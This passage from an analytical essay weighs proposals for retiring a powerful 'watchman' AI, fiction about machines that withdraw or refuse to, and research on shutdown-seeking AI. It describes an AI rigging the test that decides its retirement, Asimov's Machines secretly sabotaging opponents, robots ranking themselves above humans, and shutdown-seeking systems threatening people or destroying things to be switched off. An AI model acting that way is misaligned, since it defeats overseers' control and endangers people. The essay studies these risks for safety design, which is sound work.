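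Some of Neyman's variations would help here, though he suggests them for other reasons. Several systems with separate goals could replace the single superintelligence, with one guarding against biological threats, another preventing unsafe AI, and another negotiating between countries. People could then switch off the negotiator and see what happened without changing the others. With a single system, they would have to change the goals of the most powerful machine in the world and trust that they had changed only what they meant to.

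The recipients would also have to pass a test before each stage. A few quiet years would prove very little, since serious plots are rare, but inspectors could practise on fake ones. If they caught all of 300 fake plots, the result would show with 95% confidence only that they miss fewer than about 1% of plots (3 divided by 300). If there were five real plots a year, a 1% miss rate would let at least one through in about 5% of years. To cut that 5% to 0.1%, the inspectors would have to catch about 15,000 fake plots in a row. Even this assumes that real plotters are no cleverer than the people or machines who invented the fakes.

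Choosing a judge is as difficult as choosing a test. The watchman knows most about the dangers, but it would be setting a test that decides whether it is retired. If its aims gave it any reason to stay, it could make the fake plots slightly too hard to detect. Governments would be biased as well, since a state planning an invasion would pass the inspectors and a state afraid of one would fail them. Neyman suggests dividing the watchman into a system that decides on actions, one that checks whether they fall within the watchman's duties, and one that carries them out. The same division would suit the handback, with one group designing the test, another marking it, and neither gaining from the result.

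The powers must also decide whether a failed stage can be reversed, and who may order the reversal. If the watchman can resume a duty whenever it thinks best, people control that duty only for as long as the watchman allows. If resuming needs another consensus, a country that has just launched an invasion could veto its victim's rescue. A narrower rule might let any country under attack call the watchman back for that one case. This would work for invasions and perhaps for plagues, but not after the last stage, when the watchman may no longer be strong enough to come back.

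### What happens if the talks fail

A commenter on Neyman's post pointed out a more basic difficulty. The outcome of a negotiation depends on what each side gets if there is no deal (its BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). Countries today bargain knowing that the last resort is war. The watchman makes war impossible, so the terms of its retirement depend heavily on what replaces war as the last resort.

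The commenter thought countries could reasonably keep what they already own on Earth. This would give the richest countries the least reason to hurry the talks, since they would do well without a deal. Space has no existing ownership to fall back on.

Suppose two powers are dividing resources in space worth 100. If they fought, the war would destroy 40, and the stronger would expect to end up with 45 and the weaker with 15. A deal saves that 40, and if they split the saving equally, the stronger gets 65 and the weaker 35. Now suppose the watchman forbids war and nobody may claim anything until both agree. Neither side gets anything without a deal, so an equal split of the gain gives each 50.

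The stronger power would lose 15 by accepting the watchman, before the talks had begun. Judged on these resources alone, it would accept without compensation only if it thought the chance of war otherwise was more than 75%. It would therefore probably ask for the treaty to settle part of the division in advance, as the commenter feared. A large enough gain from peace might still make a compromise possible, but the powers would have to decide at the start some hard questions that Neyman hoped to leave until later.

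Another reason not to leave everything until later is that some deals benefit both sides only while the future is uncertain, as Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from agreeing a policy before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. Exit terms are probably like this. Before anyone knows which countries will prosper under the watchman, all of them have some reason to accept a fair rule for ending it. Fifty years later, those that have prospered will want to keep the arrangement that favoured them.

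Waiting still makes sense for questions that people don't yet understand well, such as how to govern a galaxy. But the first treaty should set the voting rule, the definition of a major power and the fallback if talks fail, because these are easier to agree on while nobody knows whom they will favour.

### One system in charge of all force

Neyman argues that creating the watchman would lock in almost nothing, because its role is small and it doesn't decide how to use the universe. Several commenters disagreed. One thought that a global monopoly on violence, with limits on space travel and enough surveillance to prevent surprise attacks, came alarmingly close to global authoritarianism, which he considered an existential risk. Another called the plan mass disempowerment and doubted that a machine could be "in charge of the world, but also really chill".

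Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes one way lock-in could happen, in which decision-makers write a constitution for an institution, give an AI the goal of enforcing it, and then give the AI the power to do so. Neyman's treaty follows the same steps but adds a retirement clause, so whether his watchman counts as lock-in depends almost entirely on whether that clause works.

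In February 2026, Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that it isn't insane to want one powerful actor during a time of extreme danger, if many groups could cause a catastrophe. He opposes the idea because any single actor probably has mistaken moral views, and because people who rise to total power are often terrible. He prefers a coalition of mainly democratic countries, which are unlikely to all become authoritarian. When they write the rules for their AI, each country also has a reason to insist that the AI must not help anyone stage a coup in another member country.

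This supports Neyman's joint treaty over a watchman that one country launches alone. But Neyman's coalition includes China, where the rule against coups would protect a government that is already authoritarian. The duty to prevent AI from making a dictatorship permanent might count against that government. The treaty's drafters would have to decide whether the rule or the duty takes priority, and China seems unlikely to sign if the duty does.

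Some proposed remedies divide the power. Neyman suggests that a Chinese watchman could oversee the United States and its allies while an American one oversaw everyone else, though he admits that this leaves open what happens when they disagree over Taiwan. A commenter preferred watchmen with completely separate territories, so that people could leave a bad watchman for one that suited them better. But a careless watchman could then let a dangerous AI escape.

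*Treaty-Following AI* proposes spreading enforcement still more widely. Each country would keep its own AI agents, which would obey their government except when an order broke a particular treaty. There would be no single ruler to retire, but other countries would have to verify that a government's agents really followed the treaty, which might reveal that government's secrets. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a proposed agreement that states would enforce through sanctions and, if nothing else worked, narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. Both plans leave power with existing governments and, contrary to Neyman's aim, leave them able to fight one another.

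A watchman that kept strictly to its duties would be the easiest to live with, but one of Neyman's readers doubted that anybody could build it. Researchers have found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. The reader inferred that training an AI to be a good watchman would give it other values too, so no country could rely on it to be neutral. This is only an analogy from much weaker systems, but if it holds, the watchman might also have opinions about whether the powers were ready to retire it.

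### Limits without an end date

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a plan for a project that can't form an international coalition but can build an aligned superintelligence alone. She wanted something less hostile than melting everyone's chips. Her most important rule, and the one she is surest of, is that nobody should predictably regret supporting the project or not opposing it. A commenter worried that the project could still threaten to punish people who hadn't supported it. If two projects were competing, a bystander who couldn't tell which would win would be in danger from both. Kosoy agreed that the rule should exclude threats.

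On Earth, her system would obey international law, and local law where the two are consistent. It could hand out cures and cheap food and lobby for reforms. It would persuade people only with valid arguments, and would generally not join international conflicts or supply weapons to either side. It could break the law if absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war. If a laboratory were about to build an AI that would kill millions, and neither persuasion nor the authorities could stop it in time, the system could sabotage the laboratory. It could also offer escape to prisoners facing execution or serious mistreatment.

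Everything more ambitious would happen in space, where the system would build colonies and invite most people on Earth to live. It would compensate countries that lost workers, for example by sending robots. Governments on Earth would keep nearly all their powers and be much freer to fight each other than under Neyman's watchman, but they might lose a large part of their populations.

Kosoy limits what the system may do but not how long it may do it. Her exception for catastrophes doesn't expire, so the system stays ready to overrule any government that allows a dangerous AI. She also promises that the system will obey the law, which suggests a way to remove it that she doesn't discuss. Countries could sign a treaty ordering it to stop operating on Earth, and it would apparently have to comply unless it decided that leaving would cause a catastrophe. It would still have its colonies, and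 probably far more power than the countries that had expelled it.

The two plans also conflict over space. Kosoy's system would build the kind of colonies that Neyman's watchman is meant to prevent, because one project would take a part of the universe before the rest of humanity knew what it was worth. Neyman thinks people should open space to claims gradually, though he has no detailed scheme for this. Kosoy relies on an open invitation, which is generous, but people who accepted would join a society whose location, founders and superintelligence others had already chosen.

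In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark imagined a system with an even narrower task. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises it as a "gatekeeper", a superintelligence that interferes only as much as it must to prevent another superintelligence. In this scenario, technological progress is "forever stymied". The gatekeeper doesn't prevent wars or divide up space, so it has fewer duties to hand back than Neyman's watchman, but it has no reason to hand them back because someone could always try to build a rival. Neyman's watchman avoids the stagnation by improving itself and letting other AIs improve behind it. However, if the major powers never agreed to retire it, it would stay as long as the gatekeeper and interfere in far more.

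## Stories in which the machine removes itself

Even a watchman that never exceeded its duties or made a mistake might harm people by staying. Yudkowsky argued along these lines in Fun Theory, his 2008 and 2009 essays on what would make a future worth living in. He thought a helpful superintelligence could take the main role in human life away from people. It might do better to improve the conditions people live under and otherwise leave them alone. Fiction writers had worried about people losing that role since the 1940s, and some imagined machines that leave.

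### Who gets the main role

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky discusses Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a rich and peaceful society run by vast machine intelligences called Minds. Its citizens live for about 400 years in perfect health and can have nearly anything they ask for. Yudkowsky mainly objects that the Minds leave them nothing important to do. Banks writes that the Culture justifies its easy life by its good works among less advanced civilisations, but a Mind could do that work faster and better, so people get small parts in it so that they can feel useful. Yudkowsky makes the same criticism of C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children help to defeat a witch whom the lion Aslan could have beaten without them.

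He asks readers to imagine keeping the health, wealth and freedom of such a society without any Minds, and he clearly expects them to prefer it. To anyone who says that the wealth depends on the Minds, he replies that this makes the Minds a necessary evil. Rescuing people can't give life a lasting purpose, because the job is over once everyone is safe.

He hopes that the people now alive will gradually grow into something like Minds, and later decide which other minds to create. He therefore thinks the first superintelligence should have no experiences if possible, because nobody can undo the creation of a new kind of conscious being. He doesn't ask this first machine to switch itself off. He objects to a superior character who overshadows everyone else, and a machine with no inner life that kept out of people's affairs might not be one. So the essay supports non-intervention more directly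 than self-deletion.

One reader pointed out that among six billion people, somebody will want to become a Mind immediately, and that person would then overshadow everyone else as a machine would have. The only way to prevent this is to hold everyone to a common pace, which the reader thought was an odd demand. The objection is stronger if the first superintelligence has left, since nothing would remain to enforce the pace. Another reader thought that humans in the Culture need the Minds, because earlier civilisations fell to people who wanted glory and power, and something has to stop the next such people.

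### Help that decides the result

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky describes two ways that help can do harm. People may stop trying because they believe help is certain to come, like some children of very rich parents. Help may also be so precise that their choices no longer make any difference. Human helpers rarely achieve such precision because they can't predict or control enough, but a superintelligence could.

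Suppose a superintelligence wants a woman to have at least $1,000,000 and foresees that she will earn $999,750 on her own. It gives her $250 and leaves. On one view, she made 99.975% of the money. On another, her work made no difference, because if she were going to sit idle, the machine would have foreseen it and given her the whole million. Yudkowsky favours the second view. He thinks a machine with a policy of giving her a million dollars, whatever she earned, would have helped her much more and interfered with her life less.

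The difference is easier to see if the machine's rule is applied to several levels of effort.

| What she earns herself | Total if the machine tops her up to $1,000,000 | Total if it always gives $1,000,000 | Total if it always gives $250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $250 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $500,250 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |

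In the bottom row, the machine that tops her up and the machine that always gives $250 make the same payment, and both could leave right after paying. They differ only in the other rows, which describe cases that didn't happen. A machine can therefore act once, leave for good and still have determined the outcome, if it chose its act by predicting the result.

Yudkowsky accepts that it is strange to care how a machine reached a decision when the decision is the same. He would not care who cured cancer, so long as somebody did. But he thinks people want to steer their own lives, and that an outside power can take this from them by choosing the outcome first. By this reasoning, a machine that stops an engineered plague and then withdraws raises little difficulty. It would be different if the machine compared every way of stopping dangerous AI and chose the one that led to the politics it liked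 best in the year 2300.

As a remedy, he suggests a world that works on improved rules, "free of meddling gods beyond that". People know that gravity makes no exceptions for them, so they don't pray to it to spare their aeroplanes but learn how it works and use it. The new rules should be stable and simple enough to use in the same way, like the background rules he had imagined in 2004. He adds that modern law fails this test, because no one can know all the regulations.

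One reader doubted that the rules could be so simple. A rule against murder is easy to state, but preventing murder requires something that can recognise it. The rules might need an intelligence behind them, and people would then live under the control of an alien mind, even if a friendly one. One reply was that human judges also follow complicated procedures, and people can predict their decisions because humans think in similar ways. Complicated rules could therefore be predictable, but something like a judge would have to remain to apply them.

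### A machine that dies when 90% of people ask

In Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (January 2009), a machine sets new background rules and then disappears. Yudkowsky gave the machine a long list of precautions and chose which one would be missing. A story like this can expose a gap in a plan, but it cannot show how likely the gap is, because the author decides what happens.

In the story, Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell to find that a fingertip he lost long ago has grown back and his wedding ring is gone. An extraordinarily beautiful woman is with him, and she came into existence five minutes earlier. A withered figure appears and explains, as a fairy tale, that a programmer raised a young AI and gave it a single wish, for people to be happy. He added 107 precautions, which among other things made the AI unwilling to lie or tamper with anyone's mind. The AI then grew up over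 about three hours, sooner than he expected.

The AI has reversed ageing, made bodies heal from injury and set guards in the air that prevent killing. It has concluded that men and women can't make each other as happy as specially designed partners could. Since it won't alter their minds, it has moved all the men to a habitable Mars with no industry and all the women somewhere else far away, and created a new kind of companion for each group. It expects people to be considerably happier after about a week. Stephen's wife and daughter are alive and well, but he won't be able to travel to them for decades.

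Stephen objects, and the AI tells him that it already knows what people would have wanted from it, but that its programmer didn't make it care. People's objections are not on its list of prohibitions. Stephen asks it to die. It answers that roughly 89.8% of humanity is now known to have asked for its death, and that one of the 107 precautions sets the critical threshold at 90%. Given the 2009 population of about 6.8 billion, the total was about 14 million requests short. The AI tells him that its changes will remain and that he should be glad it did not last longer, and then it vanishes.

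The trigger works as the programmer intended. One reader noted that the programmer had shut down a superintelligence in a controlled way, and another called the result a victory for humanity. But people could ask the machine to die only after they learned what it had done, and by then it had moved them to other planets.

The rule didn't deter the machine either. A reader asked why an AI able to predict every argument would act in a way that got it destroyed within minutes. The most convincing reply was that the precaution was an instruction to stop if enough people asked, with no penalty that the machine would try to avoid. Since its changes would outlast it, its removal prevented only whatever it would have done next.

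The threshold is also very high. In 2009, children under five were about 9% of humanity. If none of them could make the request, nearly 99 out of every 100 older people had to ask. One reader concluded that the AI must have done something worse than separating couples, perhaps leaving the children to die. Another thought the children might have been upset enough to ask too. Yudkowsky doesn't explain how the machine counts children.

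A commenter suggested that lowering the threshold to 70% or 50% would fix the problem. That would have ended the machine sooner, but probably not before the move to Mars. With a low threshold, a majority could also remove a machine that was protecting a minority from them, a risk that isn't explored in the story.

The machine might have avoided reaching the threshold by making the same changes slowly. One reader thought the story would be more disturbing if the share of people asking for the machine's death never reached 90% and then fell as they grew comfortable. A machine that wanted to stay could arrange this. The rule also gives no protection against a machine that kills people, since those it has killed can't ask for its death. Yudkowsky remarked that most programmers this careless would produce a machine that kills people.

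### What its removal leaves behind

The AI's work remains after it disappears. The guards stay in the air, so part of the system still governs people, and nobody is left who could adjust them. Some readers asked what would protect people if the guards failed or the new environment collapsed, and why the programmer had not ordered the AI to put everything back before it disappeared.

A reset might have pleased nearly everyone in the first hour. After a few years it would be much harder to justify because, as one reader pointed out, people would lose partners with whom they had been extremely happy. The partners would lose them too. Yudkowsky stresses that these companions are conscious, so sending the humans home would mean abandoning or destroying billions of new people. He had described this danger in *Amputation of Destiny*, where creating a new kind of conscious mind is the step that nobody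 can undo. A builder who wants the changes to be reversible must therefore forbid some of them from the start, as well as order a reset at the end.

One reader imagined a crueller possibility, in which the AI would have accepted a correction to its goals, but no rule gave it a reason to say so until 90% of people had asked it to die. People would then have destroyed the only thing able to repair the damage. A milder rule might have paused the AI and let people decide whether to correct it, although they would have had to trust it while it was still running.

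Readers also disagreed about whether the new world was bad. Several preferred it to the real one because nobody would age or die, and one asked why a few decades of separation should matter. Another answered that the decades were the worst part, because by the end of them the men and women would be too happy with their companions to choose to reunite. Others objected that Yudkowsky had treated the opposite sex only as romantic partners. People would also lose parents, children, friends and colleagues, and gay people don't appear in the story. His defenders replied that an AI with a badly chosen goal was supposed to overlook such things.

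Yudkowsky was surprised that so many people defended the story's world, and wondered whether some of them just liked to disagree. But he said he would probably press a button to swap the present world for it, because people are dying now and the swap would give everyone more time to work on a better AI.

If more than one person in ten shared the defenders' opinion, the threshold would never have been reached and the machine would not have removed itself. The defenders may have been an unusual group, and it's easier to accept the loss of a wife when reading about it than when living through it. Still, they disagreed after thinking about it at leisure, whereas in the story almost the whole species has to agree within minutes. A real population might object strongly and still never reach the threshold.

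### Machines that decide they are a crutch

In Isaac Asimov's robot stories, a group of powerful machines leaves without being asked. His robots obey Three Laws, the first of which forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) takes place in the 2050s, when giant computers called the Machines plan the world's economy. Small faults have begun to appear, such as a surplus of steel and a delayed canal. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects sabotage by a movement that opposes the Machines, and he considers banning the movement.

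The robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains that the Machines are causing the faults themselves. They have extended the First Law from individuals to humanity as a whole, and they reason that humanity would suffer if anybody destroyed the Machines. So they arrange small setbacks that make their opponents lose influence. They don't admit it, because the knowledge might hurt people's pride. Calvin doesn't regret this, because she thinks people never controlled the economic and social forces that shaped their lives, and the Machines at least understand those forces.

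In "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), set long afterwards, the Machines are gone. The story explains briefly that they phased themselves out when their work was done, because they believed that staying would make them a crutch for humanity, a harm the First Law did not allow them to cause. This is close to the reason Yudkowsky gave about 35 years later for keeping superintelligences out of people's way.

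The two stories concern when a machine should leave and who decides. The same law made the Machines remove their opponents when they judged that humanity would suffer without them, and later made them remove themselves when they judged that it would suffer with them. Nobody else had a say in either decision, and nobody could have corrected a Machine that reached the second judgement fifty years too late. CEV has the same weakness, because the system's own calculation determines when it stops. The advantage of letting the Machines decide is that nobody has to organise a vote and their opponents don't have to defeat them.

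The later story also describes what happens next, when people on Earth won't accept robots and the company that makes them is facing ruin. The company's research director therefore develops two robots, George Nine and George Ten, that can judge which humans they should obey. They advise him to begin with small, simple robots, such as mechanical birds and insects that help manage the environment. These need no Three Laws, and people could gradually get used to them. The company adopts the plan and puts the two Georges in storage.

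The robots keep talking to each other there whenever they have enough power. They agree that a robot should prefer the orders of whoever is most rational, educated and principled, and that differences of body don't matter. By this standard, they themselves are the human beings whose orders should come first. Their successors will be able to act on this once people are used to robots everywhere.

The Machines left so that people could make their own decisions, and one of those decisions was to build robots that could judge their makers. The Machines do not seem to have prepared for this. If they had stayed, they could have interfered, but people would have kept depending on them. In his brief account, Asimov does not say whether the Machines weighed the danger they left behind against the harm of staying.

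### Two people who end it for everyone

In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (written in 1994 and published online in 2002), a programmer named Lawrence builds Prime Intellect, a computer that follows Asimov's Three Laws and learns to rewrite physical reality. Because it must not let anybody die, it moves humanity into a simulated world, where it keeps everyone alive and grants nearly every wish.

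Centuries later, many people can find nothing worth doing. Caroline, who was old and dying before the change, spends her time letting others kill her in elaborate ways, and the computer always brings her back. She eventually finds Lawrence, and they confront Prime Intellect with the argument that its protection has harmed people. It cannot reconcile this with its laws and breaks down.

They wake on an Earth with no cities and, as far as they can tell, no other people. They are mortal again, and they live by hunting and gathering, have children and grow old. The machine's changes outlast it in Yudkowsky's story, but here the simulated world and the immortality end with the machine. The old world doesn't come back either, and the billions of people who lived inside the simulation are missing.

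The novel raises the question of who should have the power to end such a system. Caroline has good reasons for hating it, and Lawrence built it, but neither has any right to decide for everyone else. Many others were presumably content, or at least didn't want to vanish. Under a rule like the one in "Failed Utopia #4-2", the two would have had to persuade 90% of humanity, and they might have failed even after another thousand years of arguing. A rule that made the system easier to end would have suited Caroline, but it would also have let a few unhappy people decide whether everyone else went on living.

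The outcome depends heavily on what still works without the machine. Stephen Grass has a healthy body and plenty of food on Mars after his captor disappears. Prime Intellect's people exist only while it runs, so removing it is far more dangerous than removing a machine that has changed the world outside itself. A caretaker that meant to leave safely would first have to make people able to live without it. Prime Intellect had no such plan, because its makers never expected it to leave.

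### Machines that never leave

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), unlike the other stories here, the machines stay. Underhill, who sells household robots in a small town, finds that a rival firm now sells far better ones, called humanoids. Their orders are to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They begin with the housework and soon forbid anything that might cause an injury, including driving, sport and the use of ordinary tools. If somebody remains unhappy, they operate on the person's brain.

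Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to be their inventor. His own discovery had led to a terrible war, so he built the humanoids to protect people from themselves. He also made their orders impossible to change, so that nobody could turn them into weapons. He now regrets it and tries to destroy the distant machine that controls them, but fails. After the humanoids operate on him, he is cheerful and no longer wants to stop them. At the end, Underhill hurries to assure a humanoid that he is perfectly happy, and sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

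The humanoids have no trigger for leaving, and their work never ends, because people can always come to harm. Neyman wants his watchman to resist interference as firmly as the humanoids do, but he adds an agreed procedure for retiring it. Sledge gave the humanoids no such procedure, and nobody could add one afterwards, because they prevent any change to their orders, even by him.

Asimov's Machines also had an order to protect people, and they left. The main difference is that the Machines counted people's dependence on them as a harm, while the humanoids count only things like injury and distress. For the humanoids to count dependence too, Sledge would have had to include it in their orders before he switched the first one on.

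## Systems whose own goal is to be switched off

None of the makers in these stories gave a machine the goal of being switched off. Several philosophers and computer scientists have proposed this as a more direct way to make a machine leave.

### Why most goals are reasons to stay on

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a robot sent to fetch the coffee would guard its off switch, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In his book *Human Compatible*, he extends the argument to curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi.

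The robot still has this reason after it delivers the coffee because, like the broomstick, it can never be completely sure that it has succeeded and would go on checking. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call this behaviour entrenchment. They trace it to three assumptions: the machine maximises its expected score, it never gives any possible event a probability of zero, and it earns points only for reaching its goal.

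Russell limits his claim to "more or less any definite objective", which leaves room for exceptions. Conitzer's 2026 conference paper, *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, starts from one, a system whose goal is to be off. Such a system has no reason to protect itself, and once it succeeds it can't go on checking. Goldstein and Robinson add that it can hardly be mistaken about whether it has succeeded, at least if "off" means that it no longer exists. Descartes argued that whoever is thinking can be certain of existing, so a system that wonders whether it is off in this sense can conclude that it isn't.

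### A reward of zero for death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) had already shown, in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, that a small change could make one kind of agent seek its own death. They studied AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate and always picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No real machine could run AIXI, because no program can carry out its calculations exactly.

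At each step, AIXI assigns probabilities to what it might observe next, and these may add up to less than 100%. Suppose it gives 70% to a red light and 25% to a green one. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 5% as the probability that it dies, meaning that it never observes anything again. They prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero, although nobody specified that reward.

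Whether the agent prefers to die depends on whether it expects a total reward above or below zero from staying on. If it expects ten more steps with a reward of 0.6 each, staying on is worth 6 and dying is worth 0, so it stays on. If its makers subtract 1 from the reward for each step, each step is worth −0.4 and the ten together are worth −4, so it prefers to die.

| Subtracted from every reward | Reward per step | Ten more steps | Death | What the agent prefers |
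|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 6 | 0 | Staying on |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | Staying on |
| 0.7 | −0.1 | −1 | 0 | Death |
| 1 | −0.4 | −4 | 0 | Death |

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices. Here it does, because the reward for death stays at zero. If death also gave a reward of −1 at each of the ten steps, it would be worth −10, and the agent would rather stay on for −4. Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are positive, an agent that already knows how its environment works avoids any action that brings certain, immediate death. If rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it has one.

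Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could limit dangerous AI. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough, instead of improving itself into a superintelligence, and its makers would not have to define or enforce a danger level. They call the idea tentative. A suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and they consider it a significant challenge to give one a reasonably safe way to die. Negative rewards also pose a problem for anyone who wants a system to act before it leaves, because an agent that loses 0.4 at every step has no reason to do any work before destroying itself.

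### Working for the off switch

Most safety proposals try to give an AI the goals that people have, which are hard to define. Goldstein and Robinson suggest giving it a goal that people don't share but that is easy to define and reach, such as being switched off, and requiring it to complete a useful task first. They call this "beneficial goal misalignment". They and Conitzer would also confine the system so that any ability dangerous enough to worry its makers would let it reach its off switch.

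In one of the two versions Conitzer describes, the system's main goal is to be off, and its secondary goal is to help people if it can't be. Such a system leaves only by escaping the arrangement that keeps it on, possibly at a bad time. Conitzer imagines people coming to depend on it for their survival before it finds a way to switch off. If it did so using a published discovery, older versions of the system might be able to use the same discovery, so people couldn't simply fall back on them.

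In the other version, the system's only goal is to be off, and its makers promise to switch it off once it has done a reasonable job. It stops the dangerous projects so that they will switch it off. This version comes closest to acting once and then withdrawing. A CEV system must correctly estimate what people would want before it can withdraw at the right time, and the AI Nanny has many goals that conflict with withdrawing on a set date. A system that works toward its own shutdown doesn't need that estimate or a set date.

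The goal is also far easier to specify than human flourishing. Goldstein and Robinson suggest defining "off" as computing use below some threshold. In training, the makers could put a shutdown button in the system's environment and reward the system for pressing it. The same goal would work for any job, because each user could have a shutdown command and set different tasks.

A system whose goal is to be switched off will do a job in exchange for shutdown only while that is the easiest way to get switched off. Suppose it receives a penalty of 1 for each step it stays on, and its makers offer to switch it off after a job that takes ten steps. The job's total penalty is 10. The system could instead spend two steps looking for another way to be switched off, with a chance p of finding one, and do the job if it fails. Its average penalty would then be 2 + 10(1 − p), which is less than 10 if p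 is above 20%. If the makers require it to wait 30 steps after a failed attempt before starting the job, the average penalty becomes 2 + 40(1 − p), and the attempt is worthwhile only if p is above 80%.

The bargain is weaker for long jobs. If the job takes 200 steps and the makers don't punish failed attempts, trying to find another way to be switched off is worthwhile whenever p is above 1%. The design therefore suits a single short act much better than two centuries of caretaking. Distrust also weakens the bargain. If the system thinks there is a 10% chance that its makers will break their promise and keep it working for another 100 steps, the expected length of a ten-step job rises to 20 steps, and an attempt is worthwhile if p is above 10%. Conitzer also worries that such a system might waste its time looking for another way to be switched off, but expects that good decision-makers would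 give up after a short while. In this example, they would do so if each failure lowered p enough.

A more basic problem is that a system powerful enough for a pivotal act could probably switch itself off instead. If it can break into every laboratory in the world, it can probably reach its own off switch, and then it has no reason to carry out the act. Conitzer answers that a very capable system does no harm by shutting itself down without working. That is true of an office assistant, but if the system was meant to end the acute risk period, the danger remains and its makers have lost their best chance to remove it.

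Goldstein and Robinson accept that a highly capable AI might shut itself down immediately. They say this would show only that its makers had designed its surroundings badly, and that people should be relieved it wanted nothing else. They also allow that it might be impossible to design suitable surroundings for a superintelligence. Offering shutdown in exchange for the act therefore requires a system that is capable enough to perform the act but not to reach the switch by itself. Such a system may be possible if the two tasks take different skills. One that was very good at chemistry but poor at computer security could hand over a design and be switched off in return, but people would then have to carry out the act themselves.

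### Ways of leaving that do harm

Conitzer doesn't want a system to shut itself down "by blowing up the world". A system might consider this if it doubted that its off switch would work, and AIXI shows how such doubts could grow. An agent can't learn from its own death, so every risk it survives looks to it like evidence that the risk was never there. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying shrinks towards zero as it survives, even if the true risk stays high.

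Suppose an off switch works half the time, and the system starts out thinking it equally likely that the switch works half the time and that it never works. After five failed presses, the system would think there was only a 1 in 33 chance that the switch works at all. Five failures in a row would happen to a given system only about 3% of the time, but to around 31 systems in a thousand. Each of those would be almost sure that its switch was useless, and would start looking for a stronger way to be switched off.

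A reliable switch removes most of this danger. Conitzer would also write into the goal that the system should switch off quickly and gracefully, and would use research on AI that changes its surroundings as little as possible. The goal has to be worded carefully, since slightly different wordings give the system very different reasons to act.

| What the system wants | What it has a reason to do |
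|---|---|
| To press its off button | Disconnect the button and then press it, perhaps many times |
| To be off as many times as possible | Seize control of its power supply and switch itself off and on for ever |
| To have been off at least once | Nothing in particular after a restart, since it has already succeeded |
| Never to run again | Destroy every copy of itself, and perhaps anybody who could rebuild it |
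| To press the button and go off as a result | Leave quietly, if the button is reliable |

The last wording is Conitzer's compromise. The wish never to run again is the most worrying, because it gives the system its own motive for something like a pivotal act. Its goal is at risk as long as anyone has the chips and the knowledge to rebuild it, so it might wreck the laboratories even if its makers had promised it nothing. But it would have no reason to stop at laboratories. Goldstein and Robinson report a similar suggestion from a reviewer, that a system which regarded all similar AIs as itself might try to destroy the whole world to ensure that all of "itself" was off.

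A system that plans to use its shutdown button might still change the world first. Conitzer imagines it making conditions as favourable as possible for its shutdown, or preparing backup plans in case the button fails. Goldstein and Robinson reply that an attempt to disempower humanity could itself fail and leave the system running, so it would do better to try the button. People who noticed the attempt could also let the system switch off at once.

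Their reply is strong if a failed press delays shutdown only briefly. Suppose the button works 99% of the time. If a failure means 1,000 more steps of running, the risk adds 10 steps on average, and the system would spend up to 10 steps on preparations that removed it. If a failure means running forever, almost any preparation is worthwhile. The makers should therefore guarantee that a system whose button fails can try again straight away. The system should also dislike each step of running, as AIXI does when its rewards are negative, because a system that cares only about eventually being off loses nothing by spending a century on preparations.

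A system that seeks its own shutdown might also help other AIs shut down. Under some theories of rational choice, an agent should act as it hopes similar agents will act, because its choice is evidence of theirs. Conitzer points out that a system reasoning this way might go out into the world to switch off other shutdown-seeking systems before itself, hoping they would do the same for it. He suggests that the goal of shutting down without help from other AIs might be enough to prevent this, but he gives the example mainly to show how careful the makers would have to be.

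A system whose goal is to be switched off can achieve it more quickly by threatening people than by working for them. In 2015, Soares and colleagues at MIRI rejected shutdown as a goal because such a system would manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson attribute this problem to a badly designed environment, which people can correct by trial and error. In their example, a system meant to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures so that someone will turn it off. Its makers could change the next version's rewards, or shut a misbehaving system down slowly, leaving it just enough computing power to keep running but not enough to manipulate anyone.

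Shutting the system down slowly would make threats less attractive, but its makers must be able to impose the delay. A system that has hidden a virus somewhere can demand an immediate shutdown, and they would probably agree. That would show its next version that threats work better than doing an assigned task, such as drawing animals. The system might also carry out part of a threat to prove that it was serious. Trial and error is a poor way to fix these problems in a system whose first failure could be a plague, though it is reasonable for a picture generator.

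The promise of shutdown would be easy to break, because the makers could switch the system on again. If it succeeded, they might want it to act again, and if it shut down too early, they might retry with stronger barriers to shutdown. Conitzer fears an arms race in which developers keep making it harder for their systems to shut themselves down, until one finds a more dangerous way to do it. A system that expected to be restarted might want to destroy itself beyond recovery. According to Goldstein and Robinson, a system that wanted only a temporary shutdown could be dangerous for a different reason, because it might first set up defences to stop anyone from permanently disabling it while it was off.

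### Successors that stay behind

Before it is switched off, a system could leave other AIs running to make sure it stays off. Sotala and Yampolskiy found the same loophole in the Nanny's reluctance to improve itself. Goldstein and Robinson also consider a system that will be switched off once it has made enough paperclips, and so builds specialised helpers to make them faster.

They doubt that this is a serious problem. Like people, a system that builds another AI risks having it learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one dangerously. Because wanting to be shut down is a general way to make an AI safe, they expect the system to give its helpers the same goal.

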